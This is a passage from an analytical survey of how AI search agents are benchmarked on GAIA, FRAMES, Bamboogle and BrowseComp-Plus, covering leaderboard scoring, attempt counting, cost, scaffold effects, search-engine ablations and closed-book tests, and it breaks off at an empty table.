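Shen and colleagues' steering experiment is better evidence of transfer, since it compares the same agent with and without a supervisor. The supervisor had trained only with the local copy of Wikipedia. With an online search service, it raised the agent's average accuracy from 26.5% to 36.3% on FRAMES and from 16.8% to 23.8% on GAIA, while accuracy on xBench-DeepSearch stayed at 49.5%. The two gains suggest that spotting an unproductive search is a skill that applies beyond the training questions. But some of the improvement may come from adding a second, stronger model. On the Wikipedia sets, an untrained supervisor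 provided 1.8 of the 6.7 points gained, and Shen and colleagues don't report how it did on the other three tests.

On BrowseComp, by contrast, the best of Xu and colleagues' agents answered only about five of roughly 200 questions correctly, and the worst about three. These are small models and BrowseComp is very hard, so the result is weak evidence about training on Wikipedia in general. But it does limit what we can infer about these agents from good scores on Bamboogle or MuSiQue. On FRAMES, general ability also made more difference than training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, working only from instructions, scored 50.0% in the same tests, 17.7 points more than the best of the trained 7B agents.

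## Public leaderboards and the whole systems they rank

The tables in method papers mostly compare small research models. Larger commercial systems tend to appear on public leaderboards, where developers submit their systems' answers and the benchmark's maintainers score them. GAIA has such a leaderboard for its hidden questions.

### Where GAIA stands

In July 2026 the top entry on the official GAIA leaderboard scored 93.36%. It came from CustomGPT.ai, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, and dates from June 3, so another system may have passed it since. The company's announcement, *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), gives the result as 281 correct answers out of 301: 91 of 93 at Level 1, 146 of 159 at Level 2 and 44 of 49 at Level 3. The leaderboard shows 87.76% for Level 3, or 43 of 49, but only 44 fits the overall score. These totals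 also show that GAIA's 466 questions divide into 301 hidden and 165 public, not 300 and 166.

The review *Emergence of Agentic AI* (August 2026) still presents GPT-4's 2023 GAIA score of 15% as the current system's score. CustomGPT.ai's entry is 1.4 points, or about four questions, above the 92% that people scored in 2023. Most of that lead comes from Level 1, where the system got 97.8% and people got 93.9%. At Level 2, both got 91.8%.

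The scores suggest that an elaborate AI system can now answer GAIA's questions about as accurately as the people who checked them in 2023, but they don't show that it is better than people, even at this kind of task. The human score is an average of individual attempts at unfamiliar questions. The system's score is the best result of a team that worked on GAIA for five months, spent about $7,000 running models, and labelled its entry version 22. People would presumably improve too if they had months to refine their approach. The company warns that passing the human score doesn't make its system better than humans in general.

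### Entries that combine several models

Steel.dev, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists official GAIA entries up to April 2026 along with the models they use. Some of the highest are:

| Entry | Score | Correct out of 301 | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS-Agentic-Search (Alibaba Cloud) | 92.36% | 278 | Qwen, Claude 4.6, GPT-5, DeepSeek 3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.5 |
| openJiuwen-deepagent | 92.36% | 278 | GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude |
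| Lemon Agent (Lenovo) | 91.36% | 275 | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, o3 |
| JoinAI V2.2 | 90.7% | 273 | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek 3.1, Qwen 3 |
| Nemotron-ToolOrchestra (NVIDIA) | 90.37% | 272 | An 8B model that passes tasks to tools and larger models |

Each of these scores measures a whole system rather than a single model. In NVIDIA's entry, which scored 90%, a model with 8 billion parameters calls larger models that probably do much of the work, though the entry's name could suggest that the smaller model earned the score alone. The list of models can also be unreliable. CustomGPT.ai's row on the official leaderboard includes an NVIDIA model and a Qwen model that the company's announcement doesn't mention, and omits Gemini, which the announcement includes.

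The technical report *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) shows that a system's score can depend on many of its parts. JoyAgent, built by a team at the Chinese retailer JD, runs two set-ups on each question. One is a single agent with nearly all the tools, and the other divides planning, retrieval and reasoning among several agents. Another model compares their work and gives the final answer. On the public questions, the single agent scored 71.5%, the multi-agent set-up 70.3%, and the combination 75.2%. Replacing Claude 4 Sonnet with GPT-4.1 as the main model lowered the combined score to 55.8%. Keeping Claude but replacing Google with Bing lowered it to 58.8%, so the choice of search engine mattered almost as much as the choice between those two models.

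Differences near the top are also small. At least nine official entries score above 90%, and only ten questions separate the first from the ninth. The maintainers list only the best run on the leaderboard, although they average several runs in their paper where they can. Teams also submit repeatedly. JoinAI's successive versions scored 86.71%, 89.04%, 90.03% and 90.7%. Those gains may reflect real improvements, but teams see how each version scored on the hidden questions, and a team that keeps its best-scoring version will keep some lucky results as well.

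### Which questions, and how many attempts

GAIA's maintainers used to run a second leaderboard for the public validation questions, but they closed it as "no longer informative". The answers to those questions are on the web, where a search agent can find them. Researchers still use the questions because they can score their own runs and study the mistakes. According to *DAGent*, the 103 text-only questions divide into 39 at Level 1, 52 at Level 2 and 12 at Level 3.

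These choices give JoyAgent three legitimate GAIA scores that span about 15 points. It scored 75.2% on the 165 validation questions with one attempt each, and 82.4% when a question counted as solved if any of three attempts was correct (pass@3). On the hidden questions, it scored 67.1% with one attempt each.

The drop from 75.2% to 67.1% isn't due to a harder mix of levels. If JoyAgent had kept its validation accuracy at each level, it would have scored about 75% on the hidden questions too:

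(93 × 0.868 + 159 × 0.779 + 49 × 0.423) / 301 ≈ 0.75

Chance could account for part of the drop. The team probably also made design choices that happened to suit the validation questions, which they could test on as often as they liked.

A score that mixes the two ways of counting attempts can mean very little. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) corrects an earlier figure of 77.6% for Leni, the business agent that Dastidar's company sells. That figure counted the best of three attempts for Level 1 but a single attempt for Level 2, and the Level 3 results came from more than one round of testing. Dastidar rescored every stored run with GAIA's own program and reports 75.2% on one attempt and 83.0% when a correct answer in any run counted.

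Leni's Level 1 results also show why listing the best run raises a score less than pass@k does. Four complete runs got 44, 43, 43 and 43 of the 53 questions right, so the best run was only one question ahead of the others. Taking the best of three attempts at each question gave 47.

A third method is to run the agent many times and submit its most common answer. Steel.dev lists OpenAI's Deep Research at 67.36% with one attempt and 72.57% using this method with 64 attempts. Unlike pass@k, this method doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a user could get the same benefit by paying for 64 runs.

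It isn't always clear which method a team used. *Lemon Agent Technical Report* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 91.36% from a "pass@3 approach" in which the agent tries each task three times. But the score is for questions whose answers are hidden, so the team couldn't have used the answers to pick out the correct attempt. The agent itself may have chosen among its three attempts, which would be fairer than ordinary pass@3. It also stores lessons from earlier attempts for use in later ones, so the three were probably not independent.

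Comparison tables often put these different kinds of score side by side. In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their agent, NIS-Agent, on all 165 validation questions. Their table also includes three agents tested only on the 103 text questions, and for two of those three the number of attempts is unknown. Symbols in the table mark these differences, but the paper still describes NIS-Agent (72.73%) as outperforming WebExplorer (68.3%), which was tested only on the text questions.

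The table also seems to leave one text-only result unmarked. It lists an agent called MemoBrain at 79.5% on Level 1, 71.2% on Level 2, 50% on Level 3 and 71.8% overall. In a single run, those percentages fit 31 of 39, 37 of 52 and 6 of 12, or 74 of 103 overall. No whole number of correct answers out of 53 gives 79.5%, and none out of 86 gives 71.2%. NIS-Agent's 0.9-point lead over MemoBrain therefore almost certainly also comes from comparing scores on different questions.

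The same check reveals a problem in *JoyAgent-JDGenie*, whose table compares JoyAgent with four smaller agents. One of them, Search-o1, has 16.7% at Level 3. That is 2 of 12, and it isn't a possible score on the 26 Level 3 validation questions, where the closest scores are 15.4% and 19.2%. All four agents' results fit the text-only set, but the table doesn't label them that way.

The text-only set also has a smaller share of Level 3 questions. If JoyAgent's accuracy at each level stayed the same, this difference alone would raise its score from 75.2% to about 77%. Leaving out questions with images and files could raise the score further, especially for an agent that handles them badly.

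Some isolated figures are even harder to interpret. Steel.dev gives the commercial agent Manus 86.5%, but Dastidar calculates an overall score of about 73.4% from Manus's published results for each level. The higher number is probably its Level 1 score. *Agents A1*, the model card of an open model with about 35 billion parameters, reports 96.0%, which is higher than CustomGPT.ai's official score. To compare the two, a reader would need to know which questions the developers used, how they scored the answers and how many attempts they allowed.

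### What more ordinary agents score

Agents built around one model score lower than the large combinations, though their scores usually come from the public questions. *Agent Behavior as Code* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents that both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. A conventional agent modelled on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored 76.4% on the 165 validation questions, and an agent that wrote a reusable program for each task scored 72.7%. The difference is six questions and could easily be due to chance. NIS-Agent scored 81.21% on the same questions with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but Zhang and colleagues describe using a language model as the judge, whereas Qi and colleagues used GAIA's official metric.

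Qi and colleagues also wrote 378 slightly altered versions of the validation questions. The agents' scores fell to 59.5% and 57.1%, which might mean the agents had benefited from knowing the original questions. But most of the new reference answers came from Co-Sight, another AI system, with only some human checking. A version of Co-Sight scores 87.04% on the official leaderboard, so a fair number of its answers could be wrong, and an agent that answered those questions correctly would lose points.

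GAIA can still distinguish agents of this kind. *Benchmark*, a Princeton University page on agent reliability, shows 15 agents with accuracies from 12.9% to 79.2%. The questions are largely no longer useful for ranking the best combined systems, but they can still help developers choose between simpler agents.

### Accuracy and cost

The official row for CustomGPT.ai's entry gives its scores but no cost. The company's $7,000 covers all its experiments, so it doesn't show what one run costs either. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, set out to fix this kind of omission. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks through shared software that recorded every model call, at a total cost of about $40,000. Their GAIA results, published as *GAIA Benchmark*, use the 165 validation questions. The models are now old, but the comparison is still a good example of how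 to report cost:

| Model | Accuracy | Cost of the full run | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.36% | $4.97 | Yes |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 54.55% | $59.39 | Yes |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 58.18% | $73.26 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 64.24% | $122.49 | Yes |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 62.80% | $359.83 | No |
| Claude Opus 4, high reasoning | 64.85% | $665.89 | Yes |

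The last column refers to the cost-accuracy frontier (or Pareto frontier). An entry is on it if no other entry is at least as accurate for less money. GPT-5 is off the frontier because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more accurate at about a third of the cost. Anyone choosing among these entries on accuracy and cost alone can ignore those off the frontier. The choice among the rest depends on how much an extra correct answer is worth.

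Claude Opus 4 got 107 questions right and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 106, so Opus would be first on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy alone. But Opus cost $543 more for that one extra correct answer. Each figure comes from a single run, so a second run could put Sonnet ahead, and Opus would then drop off the cost-accuracy frontier.

Spending more doesn't reliably help. o4-mini did worse when set to reason more, and Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons across benchmarks. The rest of the system matters too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning also has a $113.65 entry on the leaderboard that scored only 35.76%, presumably because it ran in a different scaffold. The frontier also moves when prices change, so the leaderboard lets readers enter new prices.

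### FRAMES and Bamboogle

The best recent FRAMES scores are well above the 0.66 that Krishna and colleagues got from repeated searches in 2024, though some recent agents still fall short of it. *PANINI-DR* (2026), a paper from October 2026, compares eight research agents on FRAMES and on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, 50 of which are classed as hard. Five of the eight show the pattern:

| Agent | FRAMES | BrowseComp-Plus, all 150 | BrowseComp-Plus, hard 50 |
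|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAG | 61.9% | 27.3% | 6% |
| IterResearch | 70.5% | 54.7% | 20% |
| Open Deep Search | 76.0% | 53.3% | 28% |
| SLEUTH | 77.2% | 57.3% | 28% |
| PANINI-DR | 79.1% | 73.3% | 52% |

FRAMES clearly separates the weakest of these agents from the strongest, but it barely separates the best ones. PANINI-DR leads SLEUTH by 1.9 points on FRAMES and by 16 points on BrowseComp-Plus. The gap may be smaller on FRAMES because better searching can't easily fix errors in calculation or reading tables. Agents with similar FRAMES scores could therefore differ greatly in their ability to find obscure information.

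Bamboogle is even less suitable for comparing strong systems. The best recent score is Man and Nguyen's 77.6%, from a model with only 8 billion parameters, and none of the 2026 papers on stronger agents described here uses it in its main results. There is no direct evidence of how close the strongest systems would come to 100%. But Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so a gap between 92% and 96% would be five questions. It can still show whether training has improved a small model, if the improvement is large.

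## Controlled experiments that change one part of the agent

To find out how one part of an agent affects its score, researchers run the agent twice on the same questions and change only that part, such as the scaffold or the search engine. If everything else stays the same, any difference in accuracy comes from that change or from chance.

In a comparison table, several things usually differ between the agents at once, and adding more test questions doesn't separate their effects.

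Controlled experiments have limits too. Their results hold for the models and settings tested, and another model may respond differently to the same change. Changing only one part of the agent is also hard, because a new scaffold often comes with new tools, and the experiment then measures their combined effect.

### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

In June 2026, Starace reported a controlled test of how much the scaffold affects GAIA scores. Starace preregistered the study, which means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting any data. This makes it harder to choose, after the fact, whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The study compared three scaffolds:

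- **ReAct:** One model alternates between reasoning and using tools until it answers.
- **Planner-Actor-Rater:** A planner lists the next steps, an actor carries them out, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back.
- **Planner-then-executor:** The model writes a complete plan without using tools, then starts afresh with that plan and follows it.

Starace ran five models in each scaffold on the 53 Level 1 and 86 Level 2 questions in GAIA's validation split. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted every question three times, for a total of 6,255 planned runs, and GAIA's own program scored the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, excluding 314 runs that failed because of a software fault.

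| Model | Level 1: ReAct | Level 1: Planner-Actor-Rater | Level 1: Planner-then-executor | Level 2: ReAct | Level 2: Planner-Actor-Rater | Level 2: Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 23.4 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 83.6 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
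| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The largest gap is for Opus at Level 2, where it scored 55.8% with ReAct and 83.7% with Planner-Actor-Rater. Starace highlights this 28-point difference, but two problems make it hard to interpret.

The first problem is the software fault, which affected only the Claude models. Anthropic's service returned an error code that the client software couldn't read, which ended 43 of Opus's 258 Level 2 runs with Planner-Actor-Rater. If these runs count as wrong, Opus scores 69.8% and the gap shrinks to 14 points. Leaving them out is fairer to the scaffold but may overstate its accuracy, because the fault appeared when the program had trimmed earlier web addresses from a long run, and long runs probably come from harder questions. The true gap is therefore likely between 14 and 28 points.

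The second problem is that ReAct had different tools. The other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor, while ReAct had a web browser and no text editor. The difference in tools may also be why none of the ReAct runs hit the fault. Opus's low score with ReAct could come from the browser, the way ReAct organises the work, or both.

Only the two planning scaffolds, Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor, had identical tools, so comparing them gives the clearest evidence of how the organisation of an agent's work affects its score. The difference was just 1.3 points for Opus at Level 2, and there was no clear difference for Sonnet or GPT-5.5 at either level. However, Haiku scored about 25 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater at both levels, while Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor at Level 2. The organisation of the work can therefore matter a great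 deal, but which scaffold is better depends on the model.

### Whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold

Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold because they should need less help with planning. The Claude models fit this prediction at Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But at Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, gained as much from a good scaffold as Haiku, the weakest.

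This may be because Opus already scored above 80% on the easier questions in every scaffold, which left little to gain. When the failed runs count as wrong, Sonnet has the smallest gap of the three at both levels. Neither way of counting supports a general rule that scaffolds matter less as models improve.

Of the other two models, Gemini had a gap between its best and worst scaffolds of 6 points at Level 1 and 17 at Level 2, while GPT-5.5 had gaps of only 4 and 6. GPT-5.5's gaps may be due to chance, since even three equally good scaffolds would normally get somewhat different scores, and none of the differences between pairs of scaffolds was clear enough to rule chance out.

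Starace also predicted that planning first would help on questions that come with documents to read. It didn't, but only 16 questions had such documents. Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all ten of the Level 2 ones correctly with ReAct, so planning first couldn't improve their scores on those.

In the run records, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt at Level 2, compared with 8.8 for Planner-Actor-Rater and 6.4 for planner-then-executor. When a tool failed partway through a run, ReAct still reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% for planner-then-executor. A rater might catch a failed step, and a written plan might help the model resume, but ReAct's browser could also explain both results. Using a browser takes more steps than calling a search tool, which leaves more chances for something to go wrong.

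Other weaknesses limit how far the results apply. Starace had planned to turn on the models' reasoning mode, in which they think at length before acting, but left it off to control costs. A model that reasons first may do much of its own planning, so the planning scaffolds might help less in normal use. Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete, and all the incomplete ones used Claude models. Starace also left out Level 3, the hardest questions, and didn't run a planned final test on GAIA's hidden questions. The study gives good evidence that changing a scaffold and its tools can move a GAIA score by more than ten points, but much weaker evidence about which scaffold is best.

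### How BrowseComp-Plus separates the agent from the search engine

GAIA agents search the live web, which makes it hard to study the search engine on its own. To make this easier, Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus by taking questions from BrowseComp and collecting the documents needed to answer them. Researchers can then pair any agent with any search engine over the same documents.

BrowseComp provides answers but not the pages that support them. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer and asked it to find supporting pages. This produced usable material for 1,005 of the 1,266 questions. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours reviewing it. For each clue in a question, they marked the passage that supported it, and they checked that a person could answer the whole question from the documents. If something was missing, they searched for at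 least 20 minutes before giving up. After this review, 830 questions passed.

To make the search difficult, the team also had a model split each question into about seven smaller queries and collected the pages that Google returned for them. On average, each question has 6.1 documents with evidence, 2.9 of which contain the answer, and about 76 distracting documents.

Chen and colleagues changed only the search engine, giving most agents the same instructions and the first 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) of each of the top five search results. The table compares BM25, which matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a newer engine that uses numerical representations of text. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would score higher.

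| Agent | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high reasoning | 28.7% | 42.9% | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% | 17.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.7% | 22.4 |
| Search-R1, 32B | 3.9% | 10.4% | 6.5 |
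| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 6.9 |

Every agent did better with the newer search engine, and most needed slightly fewer searches. The documents and questions stayed the same, so the search engine is the only plausible cause of gains this large. The size of the gain depends on the agent. Qwen3-32B made about one search per question with either engine, so a better engine could do little to improve its results.

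The best three agents stayed in the same order with both search engines, and the worst two stayed at the bottom, but the five in the middle changed places. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among those five with BM25 and last with the newer engine. A team choosing among them could have picked a different model depending on which search engine it used.

Chen and colleagues also gave the models all the evidence documents. GPT-4.1 then answered 93.5% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B answered 83.3%. The gap between them was 10 points, down from 25 when they searched with the newer engine. GPT-4.1 therefore fails on BrowseComp-Plus mostly because it doesn't get the right text, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro still made many errors on FRAMES when it had the right articles. Supplying the documents slightly exaggerates the role of search, because it also removes the distracting documents that a searching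 agent has to read.

Two further experiments changed other parts of the agent. Adding a tool for opening whole documents raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%, but Qwen3-32B rarely used the tool and gained only 1.3 points. In the other experiment, which used the newer engine, the team raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B from low to high. Its accuracy rose from 13.4% to 34.6%, but its searches per question also rose from about 2 to 24, so the gain could come from thinking longer, searching more, or both. Capping the number of searches at each level of effort would help to separate the two.

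### Does the better search engine always win?

Later papers suggest that the advantage of the newer engine depends on the documents and on how the agent searches. *SAGE: Benchmarking and Improving Retrieval for Deep Research Agents* (2026), a different work from Xu and colleagues' *SAGE*, found that BM25 consistently beat engines based on numerical representations. It attributes the difference partly to its longer documents and to its agents' use of keyword queries, which plausibly suit a word-matching engine like BM25. The agents in BrowseComp-Plus wrote their queries in ordinary sentences.

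The same paper suggests that stronger agents are less sensitive to the choice of engine, but the BrowseComp-Plus results support this only in relative terms. The newer engine tripled Qwen3-32B's accuracy and raised GPT-5's by a quarter, but GPT-5 gained twice as many percentage points.

The size of the collection may also matter. Chen and colleagues added general web documents to bring the total to 9.8 million. They describe this as about 10 times the original size, but it is nearly 100 times. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the newer engine and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. The newer engine still did better, which they take as support for using the small collection. But its lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7 for Qwen3-32B and from 6.5 points to 3.6 for Search-R1. Chen and colleagues tested only the two weakest agents on the larger collection, so it is unclear whether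 the stronger agents' 14-point gains would persist there.

The agent's tools for handling results also affect which search engine looks best. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) examines whether BM25 is good enough for strong models. Its system, Pi-Serini, gives the agent separate tools for searching, reading further down the results and opening a document. The older agents it is compared with mostly get five results from a single tool. A high score for Pi-Serini could therefore come from the extra tools, so it would not show that BM25 had caught up.

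*Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) has a better control for a similar question. Its method, Sieve, lets the agent use a Boolean query to limit which documents the search engine ranks. The comparison agent has the same ranking methods and section-reading tool but can't set that limit. Sieve was more accurate in all nine comparisons, so the limit itself probably helps. But the best ranking method varied with the collection and with how the agent opened documents.

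An agent can also work without a search engine. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* gives an agent ordinary command-line tools to explore the BrowseComp-Plus documents. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* tested its own version of this approach and found that the agent was competitive on Wikipedia collections but weaker on a larger and more varied one. Narrowing the set of documents with BM25 beforehand recovered much of the loss.

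Another option is to keep the same search engine and change the queries it receives. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026), adding the agent's current reasoning to each query raised accuracy by 3.25 points on the original BrowseComp-Plus documents, without retraining the search engine. A short query often leaves out what the agent already knows and what it still needs, and the reasoning supplies some of this missing information.

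### A fixed collection or the live web

Besides making tests repeatable, a fixed collection lets researchers measure how much of the evidence an agent found. On the live web, nobody has a complete list of the pages that would have helped. With the newer engine, GPT-5 retrieved 79% of the evidence documents on average and answered 70% of the questions correctly. Researchers can also remove the evidence from a fixed collection to see what an agent still answers.

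Small improvements are easier to study this way. *CAFE* (2026), a paper on training search agents, reports exact-match scores on BrowseComp-Plus of 4.4% for a small model before training, 6.8% after standard training and 7.7% with its own method. The difference between the last two scores is only about seven questions out of 830 and could be chance, but a change in the web can't explain it.

Using the same documents doesn't keep everything else in an experiment constant. *AgentIR* (2026), which introduces a search engine trained for use by agents, reran a published BrowseComp-Plus test of gpt-oss-120B with a newer version of the software that runs the model, and got higher accuracy than the published figure. *CORE* compares three scaffolds that share the same documents and index, but one shows the agent the beginning of each matching passage and another shows an extract chosen to fit the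 query. The document collection can also change between papers. *RIVO* (2026) adds 30,206 documents, including newly checked evidence, to the original 100,195, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, even if both papers call the benchmark BrowseComp-Plus.

The most serious drawback is that the answer is always in the collection, as Zheng and colleagues point out. Chen and colleagues kept only questions whose evidence they could find and download. The dropped questions may well have been harder than average, because in many cases neither o3 nor the students could find enough evidence even though they knew the answer.

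The collection is also unusually focused, since nearly every document was included because of one of the questions. It contains many plausible distractions but lacks the mass of irrelevant material that a web search engine has to sort through. The gap shrank in the larger collection, so BrowseComp-Plus results may not apply to the web.

On the other hand, results on the live web depend heavily on the search service, as JoyAgent's tests with Google and Bing showed, and a company can change its search engine without telling anyone. A live score therefore describes only how one system performed with one service at one time.

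A fixed collection is the better place to start when testing whether a new search method or scaffold helps. If the method is meant for the web, researchers should then test it there. They can control much of that test by running the old and new versions over the same days with the same search service, so that both search nearly the same web, though it may have changed a month later.

### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

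If changing the scaffold shifted every model's score by about the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, and someone who only wanted to know which model was best could use any reasonable scaffold.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, reports evidence that seems to support this. To save money, Ndzomga looked for ways to evaluate agents on only part of a benchmark. In one test, he chose questions using results from some scaffolds, then tested them on agents in a scaffold he had held back. Across seven benchmarks, the best selection methods put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, but were much worse at predicting the agents' actual scores. On GAIA, 82 of the 165 questions closely reproduced the full ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical order.

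Ndzomga compared a ranking from some of the questions with a ranking from all of them, for the same agents in the same scaffold. A high correlation means that, in a new scaffold, the chosen questions still rank agents much as the full benchmark does. Starace cites this as a finding that rank order stays stable when scaffolds change, but Ndzomga didn't test whether models keep their order from one scaffold to another. The 82 questions are also half of the full benchmark, so the two rankings were bound to agree to some extent.

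Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, looked at the second question more directly. They used public results from Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard, which is also where Ndzomga's GAIA data came from. Their measure of agreement between scaffolds runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that models would rank the same way in any scaffold. With many questions, it is approximately:

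agreement = M / (M + S)

M is how much models differ in their average performance across scaffolds. S is how much a model's advantage depends on the particular scaffold. For GAIA, the agreement was about 0.33, so S is about twice M. But when Hardy and colleagues treated each model-scaffold pair as one system, the reliability of the ranking was 0.99. The GAIA results therefore rank the exact systems tested very reliably, but are poor at ranking the models inside them.

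The 0.33 is a rough estimate, since the GAIA data cover only two scaffolds and many models ran in just one of them. Hardy and colleagues also warn that their data don't support causal claims about replacing one scaffold with another. The individual scores do show the kind of reversal that would lower the agreement. Kapoor and colleagues ran these six, among others, in both scaffolds:

| Model | Open Deep Research scaffold | HAL Generalist scaffold |
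|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.6% | 30.3% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 55.8% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 47.9% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.5% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 24.9% | 30.3% |

Claude Opus 4 falls from first place to a tie for last. Of the 15 pairs in this table, eight keep their order, six reverse (four of them involving Opus) and one becomes a tie. Each score comes from a single run, so a technical fault could have caused Opus's fall, but someone who saw only one column would have no reason to suspect one.

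Starace's results also show some models keeping their rank across scaffolds while others move. At Level 2, with failed runs excluded, a different model comes first with each scaffold: GPT-5.5 with ReAct, Opus with Planner-Actor-Rater and Gemini with planner-then-executor. Sonnet is fourth and Haiku last in all three. If failed runs count as wrong, Opus is third every time, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini still swap places. Large differences between models tend to persist across scaffolds, but the order of the leading models can depend on which scaffold is used.

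Evidence from other kinds of task is less controlled. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on customer-service tasks. One model's score varied by as much as 27 points between scaffolds, and the models' ranking also depended on the scaffold. But each combination had only 15 tasks, so 27 points is a difference of four tasks. The paper estimates the noise from a single attempt at about 13 points.

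In coding, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that a model's public scores on one benchmark typically varied by 15.6 points between scaffolds. Resubmitting the same model and scaffold later typically moved the score by 5.4 points. The paper also reports that a formula with a fixed effect for each scaffold and each model fits the scores almost perfectly. However, the formula has 16 adjustable numbers and only 20 scores to fit, so it would fit well in almost any case. The close fit is therefore weak evidence that rankings hardly ever change between scaffolds.

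Adding questions would do little to settle which model is best on GAIA. Hardy and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar questions would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.318 to 0.325. Testing each model with more scaffolds would help much more, because averaging a model's results over several scaffolds divides S by the number of scaffolds. With S at twice M, reliability would be about 0.5 with two scaffolds and about 0.75 with six.

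## Tests that take away the search tool or the evidence

A search agent that scores 60% with a search tool might score 40% without one, but the benchmark score alone doesn't show this. Researchers can measure the difference by removing the tool and asking the same questions again. They can also keep the tool and remove the documents that support the answer, or delete a single fact from the text the model reads.

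### What recent models answer without searching

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), by researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, reports closed-book scores for six strong models from spring 2026 on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA. Each model tried every question four times without tools, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right (pass@4). Scores averaged 38.9% across the 24 pairings of model and benchmark. Kimi K2.6 had the highest score, 62.0% on BrowseComp-ZH, and MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% on BrowseComp.

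The lowest of the 24 scores was 20.4%, so all six models solved at least a fifth of the GAIA questions without tools. In 2023, GPT-4 without tools got about 4% of GAIA right. Some of the rise comes from allowing four attempts, and some may come from training on web pages that contain GAIA's public answers.

Pass@4 makes closed-book knowledge look more reliable than it is. MiniMax's average single-attempt score on BrowseComp could be as low as a quarter of its pass@4, or about 11%. The prompt also instructed the models to give their best guess when unsure. Still, BrowseComp's answers are mostly obscure, so a model that gets one right even once in four tries probably has some stored knowledge of the subject.

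The closed-book settings also differed between models. The team turned off DeepSeek V4 Pro's thinking mode but let the Kimi and GLM models reason at length. DeepSeek scored 20.4% on BrowseComp without tools and gained 49.4 points with them, while MiniMax gained 28.5. With thinking mode on in both conditions, DeepSeek might have scored higher without tools and gained less from them.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REDSearcher*, argue that the gain from tools is a better sign of search ability than the final score. Their own agent benefits from this measure, since it had the lowest score of the systems they compared without tools and improved substantially with them. The gain is useful, but it penalizes knowledge, because a model that already knows 44.5% of the answers can gain at most 55.5 points. Dividing the gain by the room for improvement partly corrects for this:

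MiniMax M2.5: 28.5 / (100 − 44.5) ≈ 0.51

DeepSeek V4 Pro: 49.4 / (100 − 20.4) ≈ 0.62

DeepSeek is still ahead, but by much less than in the raw gains. The calculation assumes that a model with tools also solves everything it could solve without them.

### Searching when the evidence is missing

That assumption fails badly when the search tool can't find any support for the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* used the fixed document collection of BrowseComp-Plus, which labels the documents that support each answer. It removed those documents and left the irrelevant and misleading ones. The agents could search as usual, but nothing they found would confirm the right answer. The table gives pass@4.

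| Model | No search tool | Search tool, evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
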